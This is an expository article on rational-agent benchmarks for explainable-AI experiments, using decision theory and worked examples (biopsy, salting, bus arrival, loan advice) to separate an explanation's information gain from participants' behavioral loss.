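# Rational-agent benchmarks for AI explanations: separating information gain from behavioral loss

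## Explanation experiments and the decision problem they set

An AI explanation accompanies a model's prediction and describes what the prediction is based on. For example, a classifier that labels a hotel review as fake might highlight the words that most influenced the label. Developers add explanations to decision-support software partly in the hope that people will make better decisions. A doctor who knows why a model rates a patient as high-risk, for instance, can more easily spot a wrong rating. Researchers use rational-agent benchmarks to check this hope against experimental data. They compute the score that an ideal decision-maker could expect to earn given the same display that participants had, then compare participants' actual scores with it.

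Such a yardstick is needed because experiments in explainable AI, the research field that develops these explanations, repeatedly find that people who have an explanation decide about as well as people who do not. Jessica Hullman, in her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, notes that this result could reflect a fault in the explanation or a task on which it had little potential to help. In terms of information, either the display held nothing more that could have improved people's choices, or it did and participants didn't use it. Average accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two cases, which call for different remedies. If there was nothing more to gain, training participants won't help, and the researcher needs another explanation or another task. If participants left useful information unused, training or a clearer layout might help them use it.

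### How a typical study works

Participants in these experiments are often crowdworkers, and sometimes students or doctors. They make decisions about a series of cases. For each case, all participants see the material to judge (a review, an X-ray, a loan applicant's details) and the AI's prediction, and some also see an explanation. They then make the final choice. The researcher knows the right answer and scores the choice, usually as correct or incorrect, sometimes with a bonus payment attached. Participants are randomly assigned to see explanations or not, so a difference between the groups' average scores reflects the explanation rather than a prior difference between the participants.

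A study that compares people given a prediction and an explanation with people given no help measures the combined effect of the two aids, which may come entirely from the prediction. Giving the comparison group the prediction too isolates the effect of the explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), one group received only the prediction, while others also read explanations by a large language model; the explanations designed to persuade did not improve decisions. A study can also reveal the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does.

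Feature attributions and example-based explanations both recur in this literature. Feature attributions, also called feature highlights, give each part of the input a weight for its contribution to the prediction, often shown as a heatmap over words or pixels. Two popular techniques compute these weights. LIME varies the input slightly and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory. Example-based explanations show similar cases from the data. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses two versions with a model that reads chest X-rays: the most similar case with the same predicted label, and the most similar case with a different one.

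The remaining type is stated confidence, the probability the model assigns to its prediction being right. Researchers disagree on whether this counts as an explanation. Many studies treat it as part of the prediction, which Hullman finds ironic because a probability of being correct, unlike a heatmap, is directly relevant to the choice.

### What the experiments find on average

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of experiments in which people worked with an AI system. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 met their criteria. These 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, report 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To qualify, an experiment had to report the performance of the humans alone, the AI alone and the two combined.

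Vaccaro and colleagues measure effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over people alone augmentation and a gain over the better of the two synergy. In one experiment in their set, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This was augmentation without synergy, since the AI improved people's accuracy but they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

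Explanations made no significant difference to either measure, and neither did stated confidence. The supplement to the preprint version, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), gives the figures:

| Condition | Effect sizes | *g* against the better of human and AI | *g* against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
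| Without explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| With stated confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |
| Without stated confidence | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |

Later papers sometimes report these counts imprecisely. Guo and colleagues, for instance, describe a meta-analysis as covering 370 studies, roughly half of them with explanations. The 370 are effect sizes, and one experiment can contribute several. Of these effect sizes, 38% involve an explanation.

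Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on the type of task and the relative skill of human and AI, both of which did matter. The comparison does not support advice that strong. The table pools conditions from different experiments, with different tasks, models and participants, so it is not a controlled test of adding an explanation to a prediction. The results also vary widely, and about 98% of the variation in the synergy figures reflects something other than sampling error. And if explanations could not have helped in many of the tasks, their average effect in those tasks is a poor guide to what they could do elsewhere.

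*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides a more direct test. It pooled only experiments that assigned different people to different conditions, and compared people who had a prediction and an explanation with people who had AI support without an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, the explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy in such a study had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that would be a gain of a little under one point. Without the studies that Haag rated at high risk of bias, the estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the prediction. These differences are well within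 what chance would produce. The comparison with people who had no AI support gives 0.52, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction. Some of the comparison groups behind the 0.09 estimate also had the model's stated confidence, so a few of the experiments compare one kind of explanation with another.

Two other papers from 2026 bear on how far the older averages still hold. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date, covers newer studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 set. It also finds that people do better with the AI than alone, but that the pair does worse than the better of the two working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the original 74 papers and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. In the typical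 study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right.

Results differed in the few studies that did give this feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.31. When they had both, the combination performed better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. The positive estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies randomized feedback, so some other feature of those studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original supplement has 142. Still, the averages may hide an effect of feedback. Participants who never learn the right answers have little chance to discover which explanations go with correct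 predictions, so they may fail to use information that the explanations do contain.

### The biopsy decision

Researchers can tell whether useful information was available only if they specify exactly what the participant was deciding. Decision theory provides the terms for this, which Guo and colleagues introduce with the example of a physician who must choose whether to order a biopsy, an invasive test for a disease.

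The **state** is whether the patient has the disease (*s* = 1) or does not (*s* = 0), which the physician does not know when choosing. The **action** is to do the biopsy (*a* = 1) or skip it (*a* = 0). The **payoff** assigns a score to each combination of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount ε, between 0 and 1, in either state, because nobody observes the state without the test. This simplification gives missing a disease the same score as avoiding a needless biopsy. A researcher who thinks missing a disease is very harmful can express that only by making ε small.

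The **prior** is the probability of each state before the physician learns anything about the particular patient. A **signal** is anything the physician sees before choosing, which here includes the X-ray, the AI's risk score and the explanation. Signals are useful because they go together with states more or less often, and the full record of how often is the **information model**: the joint probability distribution of signals and states. Guo and colleagues estimate theirs from hospital records and chest X-rays. A made-up version with a single signal, an AI that either flags a patient or does not, fits in a small table for 1,000 patients:

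| Signal | Disease | No disease | Probability of disease given the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 240 | 160 | 240 / 400 = 0.60 |
| No flag | 60 | 540 | 60 / 600 = 0.10 |
| All patients | 300 | 700 | 0.30 (the prior) |

The last column shows Bayesian updating. The physician starts from the prior of 0.30, sees a flag, and moves to the **posterior**, the probability of disease among patients with that signal. The posterior *p*(*s* | *v*) of state *s* after signal *v* is the joint probability *p*(*v*, *s*) divided by *p*(*v*), the overall probability of the signal. An explanation splits the rows further. Flagged patients whose heatmap highlights the lung would form one row and those whose heatmap highlights the edge of the film another, each with its own posterior.

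The payoff determines which choice is best for a given posterior. When the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an expected payoff of *p* and skipping it has a payoff of ε, so the physician should do the biopsy whenever *p* is greater than ε. Guo and colleagues use an ε of 0.5 for their demonstration. At that value, the physician in the made-up example would skip every biopsy based on the prior alone, but with the AI's help would biopsy flagged patients and skip the rest. If ε is 0.7, the physician should skip every biopsy, because even a flagged patient has only a 0.60 chance of disease. If ε is 0.05, the physician should biopsy everyone. In both cases the AI is as accurate as before, but its flag doesn't change any decisions.

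An experiment can therefore find no benefit from a signal that carries information about the state. The benefit depends on the payoff and the prior as well as the signal, so the rational benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's score, is defined for a whole decision problem rather than for an explanation alone. In most of the experiments behind the averages above, the payoff is accuracy, with 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The best choice is then the more likely of the two labels, and a signal matters only when it moves the probability of a label across one half.

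Some studies ask participants for a probability instead of a choice, and an obvious payoff scheme can then reward exaggeration. Suppose a participant earns whatever probability they gave to the state that turns out to be true. Someone who believes the chance of disease is 0.6 would expect to earn 0.52 by reporting 0.6 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 0.60 by reporting 1. A **proper scoring rule** is a payoff under which no other report earns more, on average, than one's true belief. Guo and colleagues show that any payoff for actions can be converted into such a rule by paying participants what the best action, given their reported probability, would earn in the true state.

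In the biopsy problem with ε at 0.5, a report above 0.5 therefore earns what a biopsy would earn, and a report below it earns 0.5. For a participant who believes 0.6, reporting 0.6 is optimal, but reporting 0.9 does just as well because both reports lead to a biopsy. To distinguish a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.9, researchers can use a stricter rule such as the quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared distance between the report and the outcome. Under that rule, the same participant expects a score of 0.76 from reporting 0.6 and 0.67 from reporting 0.9.

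## The score without information and the score with perfect use

In the made-up biopsy example, with ε at 0.5, a physician who skips every biopsy earns 0.50 per patient. One who biopsies every flagged patient and no others earns 0.54 on average (0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.50), and nobody with the same AI can do better. The flag can therefore add at most 0.04. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of calculation for experiments that compare charts, but it works for any signal, including an explanation.

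Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of action *a* in state *s*. The **rational baseline** is the expected score of an ideal agent who knows the prior but sees no signal, and so has to take the same action in every case:

*R*₀ = maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

The **rational benchmark** is the expected score of an ideal agent who sees the signal *v*, updates to the posterior, and picks the best action for it:

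*R*ᵥ = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *v*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

The **value of information** is the difference Δ = *R*ᵥ − *R*₀. The agent chooses one action for all cases in the baseline, *R*₀, but chooses again after each signal in the benchmark, *R*ᵥ. Δ is never negative, because an agent who sees the signals can still ignore them and take the same action every time. It is zero when no signal would change the best action.

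### Salting a parking lot

Wu and colleagues illustrate these quantities with an invented experiment. Participants see a forecast of the day's low temperature and decide whether to salt a parking lot. They score 0 if they salt and it freezes, or if they don't salt and it stays above freezing. They lose 10 points if they salt and it stays above freezing, and 100 if they don't salt and it freezes.

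Every forecast centers on 5°C, but some are less certain than others. The temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally likely. The wider the spread, the greater the chance that the temperature reaches zero. The expected scores follow directly:

| Spread of the forecast | Chance of freezing | Expected score, no salt | Expected score, salt | Better choice |
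|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 | No salt |
| 3°C | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 | No salt |
| 4°C | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 | Salt |
| 5°C | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 | Salt |
| Unknown (the prior) | 7.96% | −7.96 | −9.20 | No salt |

The last row applies to an agent who has no forecast. The prior chance of freezing, 7.96%, is the average of the four chances above it. At that probability, the agent's best choice is never to salt, so the rational baseline is −7.96.

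An agent who sees the spread salts whenever 100*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when the chance of freezing exceeds 1/11 (about 9.1%). Wu and colleagues give the threshold as 0.1, which leads to the same four choices. The agent salts for the two wide forecasts and not for the two narrow ones. Averaging the better score from each of the four rows gives the rational benchmark, −5.69. The value of information is the difference between −5.69 and −7.96, or 2.27 points per decision.

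All of that gain comes from the two wide forecasts, because the narrow ones lead to the choice the agent would have made anyway. The widest alone accounts for more than four-fifths of it. The benchmark is well short of the perfect score of 0, since even someone who reads the forecast flawlessly will sometimes waste salt or fail to salt before a freeze. A researcher who compared participants with a perfect record would count those unavoidable losses as mistakes.

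Three of the displays in the example show the spread: one as an interval, one as a color gradient, and one as an animation of possible temperatures. The ideal agent earns −5.69 with any of them. The fourth display shows only the expected temperature. Since that is always 5°C, participants see the same picture in every trial and can learn nothing about the day in question. The posterior equals the prior, the ideal agent earns −7.96, and the value of information is zero. If participants did badly with this display, a researcher might conclude that they had misread it, even though it contained nothing they could use. The display is uninformative partly because of how the researcher generated the cases. If the expected temperature had varied from day to day, the same display would have given participants useful information.

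### Why the baseline is not random guessing

Researchers often use chance performance as the low point for comparison. In the salting task, a participant who decides by tossing a coin has an expected score of −8.58, while one who ignores the forecast and never salts has an expected score of −7.96. The second participant beats chance without using the display, so a score above chance isn't evidence that anyone used it. Scoring above the rational baseline of −7.96 is evidence of use, because that is the highest expected score anyone can achieve from the prior alone. Luck can raise a score over a small number of trials, so Wu and colleagues compare the baseline with an expected score, usually estimated from a statistical model of participants' responses.

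Participants who score below the baseline may have learned nothing from the display, but the score alone doesn't show this. Suppose a participant thinks that narrow forecasts are the ones to act on, and so salts for the two narrow forecasts but not for the two wide ones. This participant's expected score is −11.47, far below the baseline, even though they have distinguished the risky days from the safe ones perfectly and only drawn the wrong conclusion from the difference. Wu and colleagues detect such cases with the calibrated score, which rates the information that participants' answers contain about the state.

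A score between the two ends measures how much of the available information participants turned into better choices. Someone who salts for every forecast except the narrowest has an expected score of −6.87, which is 1.08 points above the baseline, or 48% of the value of information.

Participants often don't know the prior, because many experimenters never state it, so those who ignore the display may score below the baseline. Wu and colleagues defend the baseline as a test of whether participants used the display, which requires it to be the best score possible without the display. They don't intend it to predict how inattentive people will score. They add that participants who see the outcome of each trial can learn which fixed action scores reasonably well. In *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman concedes that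 when participants were never told the prior, part of their shortfall from the benchmark comes from not knowing it, and that strictly the definitions should allow for this.

### The bus study on a different scale

Wu and colleagues found that the choice of scale matters in practice when they returned to an earlier experiment on bus arrival times. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls, Hullman and colleagues asked 408 people to decide when to be at a bus stop. Each participant worked through up to 40 forecasts in one of three scenarios. In the brunch scenario, for example, participants earned 8 coins for every minute at home watching television and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute at the stop. Some saw only a single predicted arrival time. Others also saw the uncertainty described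 in words or shown in a chart, such as a quantile dotplot, which represents the possible arrival times as stacked dots, each equally likely.

Fernandes and colleagues divided the expected payoff of each choice by the highest expected payoff available on that trial. By the last trial, choices made with a 50-dot plot averaged 97% of that maximum, 5 percentage points more than choices made with a single predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8). Their model predicted that about 80% of decisions with the 50-dot plot would reach at least 90% of the maximum.

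These figures sound excellent until one asks what a person could earn without looking. Wu and colleagues calculated the payoff, in coins per trial, from picking the best single arrival time and keeping to it whatever the forecast:

| Scenario | Rational baseline (prior alone) | Rational benchmark | Value of information | Baseline as share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch | 1,078.7 | 1,171.8 | 93.1 | 92.1% |
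| Festival | 767.5 | 852.0 | 84.6 | 90.1% |
| Museum | 1,850.2 | 1,919.4 | 69.3 | 96.4% |

An agent that ignores the display already scores more than 90% of the optimum in every scenario. A score of 97% of the optimum would therefore capture 62% of the value of information in the brunch scenario, 70% in the festival scenario and only 17% in the museum scenario.

The percentages were so high partly because the payoffs include a large sum that has little to do with the forecast. Anyone who catches the bus in the brunch scenario collects 1,260 coins for 90 minutes with friends. If the researchers had subtracted 1,000 coins from every payoff, the differences between choices would have stayed the same and the value of information would still have been 93.1 coins, but the baseline would have fallen from 92% of the optimum to 46%. Unlike a share of the value of information, a percentage of the optimum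 depends on where the experimenter sets zero.

Participants still seem to have used the forecasts. Wu and colleagues estimated that average scores over all trials were above the baseline for every display in the brunch and festival scenarios. In the museum scenario, only the interval display scored below it, and only slightly. The ranking of the displays did change, with text displays first in each scenario and the 50-dot plot, the original winner, fourth, fourth and eighth. This new ranking deserves less weight than the baselines because Wu and colleagues averaged over all trials, while the original ranking used only the last one. They also report matching the original payoffs only to within 100 coins, which is more than the whole value of information in any of the scenarios.

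The bus study points to the opposite lesson from the expected-temperature display. Each forecast in it had a different mean, so an ideal agent who sees only the single predicted time can identify the forecast and work out the entire distribution. That agent does as well with the predicted time alone as with the richest chart. The most cautious text display, which gave a time that the bus had a 99% chance of arriving at or after, lost between 5% and 7% of the value of information because different forecasts could produce the same sentence. By this accounting, dotplots had a 5-point advantage over the single predicted time because people could use them more easily, not because they contained extra information. But the accounting assumes that the ideal agent knows which spread goes with which predicted time, and a participant would have had to learn that from 40 trials.

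### Does the payment reward looking?

Neither the baseline nor the benchmark requires participants, so a researcher can compute both before running the experiment. Hullman suggests two uses for them then. One is to compare the value of information with the range of possible scores. In the salting task, the value is 2.27 points while scores on a single trial range over 100, which leaves little room for a good display to stand out. Large differences between displays might still appear, but only because people did very badly with one of them. At the extreme, if every participant judges the same case, there is no uncertainty about the state, so the baseline equals the benchmark and the method has nothing to measure.

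Both scores can also be converted into money. Suppose the salting experiment pays $1 per trial plus one cent per point. An ideal agent then expects to earn 92.0 cents per trial by ignoring the forecast and 94.3 cents by studying it. Wu and colleagues judge this incentive, a raise of 2.3 cents or 2.5%, badly designed. The bus study has the same weakness. Over all 40 trials, perfect use of the display would have raised a participant's pay by about 6 cents in the brunch scenario, 28 cents in the festival scenario and 4 cents in the museum scenario. These raises are between 2% and 7% of what a fixed arrival time would earn.

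To strengthen the incentive, Wu and colleagues propose subtracting from everyone's pay an amount that almost every participant would earn. The second experiment they reanalyze, by Alex Kale and colleagues, used a similar deduction. Participants managed a fantasy sports team and used charts of predicted scores to decide whether to pay for a new player. They started with 108 million in play money, and only the amount above 150 million at the end counted toward their bonus. Someone who ignored the charts could expect to finish a little above that threshold, so most of the additional earnings from reading them turned into real money. The expected payment was $1.66 without the charts and $2.17 with perfect use of them, about 31% more.

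The check assumes that people respond to payment, which some researchers doubt for online experiments. Participants may also fail to notice that the incentive is weak and work hard anyway. Even so, a researcher who pays a flat fee can use the value of information to see whether the task leaves room for improvement.

Psychologists had raised the same worry half a century earlier. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) compare a subject who doesn't care about the experiment (the grasshopper) with one who is clever and greedy (the ant). The payoffs have failed if the grasshopper's expected earnings are not considerably worse than the ant's. They argue that this failure is common wherever people choose from a continuous range, because expected earnings are nearly flat around the best choice, so a person can miss it by a good deal and lose almost nothing.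 Choosing a minute to arrive at a bus stop is one such decision.

### From ideal observers to a scale with two ends

The upper end of the scale also comes from perception research, where it is called the ideal observer, a theoretical machine that makes the best possible use of the information in a stimulus. Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009), in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, trace the method to a 1958 article by Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall on the detection of sounds. Tanner and Birdsall compared people with the ideal observer on sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise. They defined a person's efficiency as the square of the person's sensitivity divided by the square of the ideal observer's, so a listener with half the ideal sensitivity is 25% efficient. When people do worse on one task than on another, efficiency helps show whether the stimulus held less information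 or people made poorer use of it. Explanation experiments face the same ambiguity.

The modern definition of the ideal observer is almost identical to that of the rational benchmark. In *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance*, Geisler, Burge and colleagues (2014) describe an ideal observer that combines a prior with the stimulus to form a posterior, then picks the response with the highest expected utility. They stress that it is usually meant as a standard for measuring real observers, not as a model of them. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their rational agent.

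Wu and colleagues added the lower benchmark, the score without information. Perception researchers had less need for one because sensitivity in a detection task has a natural zero. Someone who can't tell signal from noise has a sensitivity of zero, however often they answer "signal." Coins, points and percentages of correct answers have no such zero. In the festival scenario, a person who ignored the forecasts could collect 767.5 coins a trial, and a reader needs the baseline to recognize that sum as the score for having learned nothing.

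## Splitting an explanation's effect into information and use

Researchers usually report an explanation's effect as the difference in average score between participants who saw it and those who did not. With a rational benchmark for each group's display, they can split that difference into a part due to the information displayed and a part due to how well participants use it.

Let *R* be the rational benchmark for the original display and *B* the average score of the participants who used it. The behavioral loss is the shortfall between them, *L* = *R* − *B*. Let *R*′, *B*′ and *L*′ be the same three quantities for the display with the explanation added. Since *B* = *R* − *L* and *B*′ = *R*′ − *L*′, subtracting one from the other gives

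*B*′ − *B* = (*R*′ − *R*) − (*L*′ − *L*)

The left side is the **behavioral value** of the explanation, the change it causes in participants' average score. The first bracket on the right is the **information gain**, the increase in an ideal agent's expected score. Like the value of information, it is never negative. The second bracket is the change in behavioral loss, which can be positive or negative.

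The equation follows from the definitions, so no experiment can contradict it. It is useful because the information gain depends only on the cases and the display. A researcher who has computed both benchmarks and measured both scores can find the change in loss by subtraction. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, derive a similar split for the effect of an AI's recommendation.

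### An invented example: loan advice with a flag

Suppose participants judge whether loan applicants will repay, and their score is the percentage they get right. An AI advises them using bank records they can't see. A flag next to the advice is green if those records were complete and red if they had gaps. Half the flags are green. The AI is right on 95% of the green cases and 60% of the red ones. People working alone are right 70% of the time, regardless of the flag's color or whether the AI is right. To keep the arithmetic simple, the ideal agent learns about an applicant only from the participant's own answer, the AI's advice and, in one condition, the flag.

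The AI is right on 77.5% of cases overall. Without the flag, the ideal agent can't tell good advice from bad, so it follows the AI whenever the two answers conflict and scores 77.5%. With the flag, it follows the AI on green cases and the participant on red ones, and averages 82.5% (half of 95 plus half of 70). The information gain is 5 percentage points.

Suppose participants average 76 with the advice alone and 79 with the flag. The last row of the table is for a third display, in which a sentence repeats the advice.

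| Display | Rational benchmark | Participants' score | Behavioral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 77.5 | 76 | 1.5 |
| Advice and flag | 82.5 | 79 | 3.5 |
| Advice and a sentence restating it | 77.5 | 77 | 0.5 |

The flag raised scores by 3 points, which is the information gain of 5 minus a 2-point growth in loss. The loss more than doubled, but people's choices may still have improved on both green and red cases. Perhaps, without the flag, they sided with the AI in 80% of conflicts, which would give them a score of 76. With it, they may have sided with the AI in every conflict on a green case and 70% of those on a red case, which would give them 79. The loss grew because the flag raised the best achievable score by 5 points but participants' scores by only 3. The remaining loss of 3.5 points would then come entirely from siding with the AI too often on red cases. Had they ignored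 the flag, they would still have scored 76 and their loss would have been 6.5.

The restatement has no information gain, since anyone who has seen the advice could write the same sentence. It might still raise scores to 77 by drawing attention to advice that people would otherwise have skipped. That one-point increase would come entirely from better use of the advice, and only another half point would be possible. A researcher could improve on the flag by training participants to distrust the AI on red cases. Training would add very little to the restatement, so the researcher would do better to look for new information to display.

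Because the loss can't fall below zero, the identity implies that an explanation can raise the average score by at most its information gain plus the loss that existed before, which is 6.5 points for the flag and 1.5 for the restatement. Wu and colleagues suggest a related check for experiments that compare charts. If a researcher attributes an effect to the extra information in one display, the effect can't be larger than the difference between the two displays' benchmarks. A larger estimate must be too high, perhaps because of sampling error. In the loan example, a 6-point rise with the flag is possible, but at least 1 point of it would have to come from better use of the information participants already had.

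The agent in this example chooses case by case whether to follow the human or the AI, an approach that comes from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Instead of a rational baseline based on the prior alone, that paper uses the score from always following the better of the human and the AI, which is 77.5 here. The benchmark for the advice alone is also 77.5, so participants without the flag could have beaten the AI only by luck, however carefully they weighed its advice. A meta-analysis would count their result as another failure of synergy. The flag makes synergy possible, and participants who score 79 have achieved it.

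### Three values for an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), the source of the biopsy problem, defines three values. The first indicates whether the task contains useful information that an explanation could help reveal. The second indicates whether that information goes beyond what people already use, and the third whether people decide better when they get the explanation.

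In the definitions below, *X* stands for the features of a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and *H* for the decision people make about it without the explanation. *R*(*X*) is the rational benchmark for an agent who sees the features, and *R*₀ is the rational baseline for an agent who knows only the prior.

| Value | Definition | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | *R*(*X*) − *R*₀ | Cases with known outcomes |
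| Human-complementary value | *R*(*H*, *X*) − *R*(*H*) | The same cases, with people's decisions on them |
| Behavioral value | *B*′ − *B* | An experiment with and without the explanation |

The formula for the "theoretic value of explanation" does not include the explanation. Heatmaps and similar displays are functions of the features and the model's prediction, and the prediction is a function of the features. An ideal agent who has the features therefore gains nothing from such a display, as the next section proves. For a given task, the theoretic value is the same for every heatmap method. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, calls this upper bound "a property of the task, not the specific method."

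The theoretic value therefore helps in choosing a task. If it is small, even an explanation that helped people understand each case perfectly could raise their performance only a little above the rational baseline. Information gain instead measures what the explanation adds to the rest of the display. A heatmap can have an information gain of zero in a task with a large theoretic value. The flag in the loan example has a positive information gain because it depends on bank records that are not in the display.

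Human-complementary value takes account of what people already know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define it more generally, for any signal and any decision-maker, including an AI. They assume that people's decisions vary with the information they use, so an ideal agent who sees the decisions can recover the useful part of that information. If a signal adds little to what the agent can learn from the decisions, either it has little bearing on the choice or people have already used it.

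Comparing the first two values helps separate these possibilities. In one example, Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider a real estate agent who estimates house prices. Knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material reduces an ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with knowing only the distribution of prices. If the ideal agent already has a person's estimate, the same features reduce the error by 9 points. The features clearly matter to the price, so the smaller second reduction suggests that people's estimates already contain much of the information.

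In the loan example, an ideal agent who knows only people's own answers scores 70. The AI's advice adds 7.5 points, and the advice with the flag adds 12.5. The same calculation can measure what people add to the AI. Without the flag, they add nothing, because the best policy is to follow the AI every time. With the flag, they add 5 points, because the ideal agent can now identify the cases in which people's judgment is better than the AI's.

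Jessica Hullman recommends that developers of a new explanation method compute the theoretic value first and the human-complementary value second, and run an experiment only if both are high. This would prevent many experiments that are unlikely to succeed, but the second check can also reject a useful explanation. In the made-up biopsy example, an AI flags 40% of patients and the best policy is to biopsy only those. A physician who misread the flag and biopsied only the other patients would earn 0.26 per patient instead of 0.54. The flag has no human-complementary value in this case, because an ideal agent could work out every flag from the physician's decisions. Yet a short note explaining what the flag means could more than double the physician's score. Hullman's claim is narrower than her recommendation. When the human-complementary value is small, she sees little reason to expect an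 explanation to help people extract more information about a case. The explanation could still help them act on the information they have.

### Independent and contextual parts

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given task, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman divide it in a way that does depend on the explanation. Writing *Z* for the explanation,

*R*(*X*) − *R*₀ = [*R*(*Z*) − *R*₀] + [*R*(*X*) − *R*(*Z*)]

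The first bracket is the **independent part**, the value an ideal agent could gain from the explanation alone. The second is the **contextual part**, the value the features add once the agent has the explanation. Replacing one explanation with another can change how the value is divided between the two parts without changing their sum.

The division corresponds roughly to two ways Hullman thinks an explanation can help. It can give information about the state directly, as when it states the probability that the prediction is right. Or it can "unlock" information in the features by letting people compare the model's use of them with their own understanding. For example, a heatmap centered on the heart might reveal little about whether the patient is ill, so its independent part would be small. It could still lead a physician to look at the heart again and notice that it is enlarged. The contextual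 part indicates how much information remains in the X-ray for the physician to find, but not whether the heatmap will help find it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply these definitions to the biopsy decision with real chest X-rays. The disease is cardiac dysfunction, and two blood tests with age-dependent cutoffs determine the true state. The explanations are LIME and SHAP heatmaps and two kinds of similar cases. With the payoff for skipping a biopsy set at 0.5, the total theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline from the prior alone. To gain 0.12 over a policy of skipping every biopsy, an agent would have to order 24 more correct biopsies than needless ones for every 100 patients. This is a substantial gain, so there is room for an explanation to help. However, the 0.12 is the same for all four explanations, so it is not a reason to prefer any of them.

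The human-complementary value in this example needs more caution, because the data contain no biopsy decisions by physicians. Guo, Ustun and Hullman derived the "human" decisions from radiology reports by rule, using labels for findings such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. A radiologist may have noticed something that the labels or the rule left out. The calculation would then count it as information that people lacked, making the human-complementary value too high. Even real yes-or-no decisions would leave out some of what physicians know, since a physician who is nearly certain of disease and one who only leans toward it may both order the biopsy.

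### When the behavioral value is negative or very large

Unlike the other two values, the behavioral value can be negative. By the identity, this happens when the loss grows by more than the information gain. Suppose participants in the loan example take a flag of either color as a warning and side with the AI in only half of conflicts. Their average falls from 76 to 73.75, a change of −2.25. The flag still has an information gain of 5, but the loss has grown by 7.25, from 1.5 to 8.75. If the explanation had been redundant, with no information gain, the fall in score would have equaled the growth in loss. In both cases the explanation made people use the display less well, so the researcher should change how the explanation looks or what people learn about it, or remove it.

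The behavioral value can also exceed the theoretic value, even though the theoretic value assumes perfect use of the features. This is possible because the theoretic value is measured from the rational baseline, *R*₀, while the behavioral value is measured from participants' score without the explanation. Since nobody can expect to score above *R*(*X*) with these signals, the behavioral value can exceed *R*(*X*) − *R*₀ only if participants started below *R*₀.

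An explanation's behavioral value can exceed its theoretic value when a physician orders too many tests. In the hypothetical biopsy example, the baseline is 0.50 and the benchmark is 0.54, so the theoretic value is 0.04. A physician who biopsies everyone scores 0.30. If an explanation persuades this physician to biopsy only flagged patients, the score rises to 0.54, so the behavioral value is 0.24, six times the theoretic value. But the physician could have gained 0.20 of that without any information about individual patients, by ordering no biopsies. A researcher who gets such a result should add a comparison group that learns the prior and the payoffs but sees no explanation, since that group might achieve most of the improvement.

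If participants started above the baseline and the behavioral value still exceeds the theoretic value, then by definition their score with the explanation is above *R*(*X*), the supposed ceiling. They may have been lucky in a small sample, or the researcher may have estimated the ceiling too low. Participants may also have known something that the information model omits, such as a patient's medical history.

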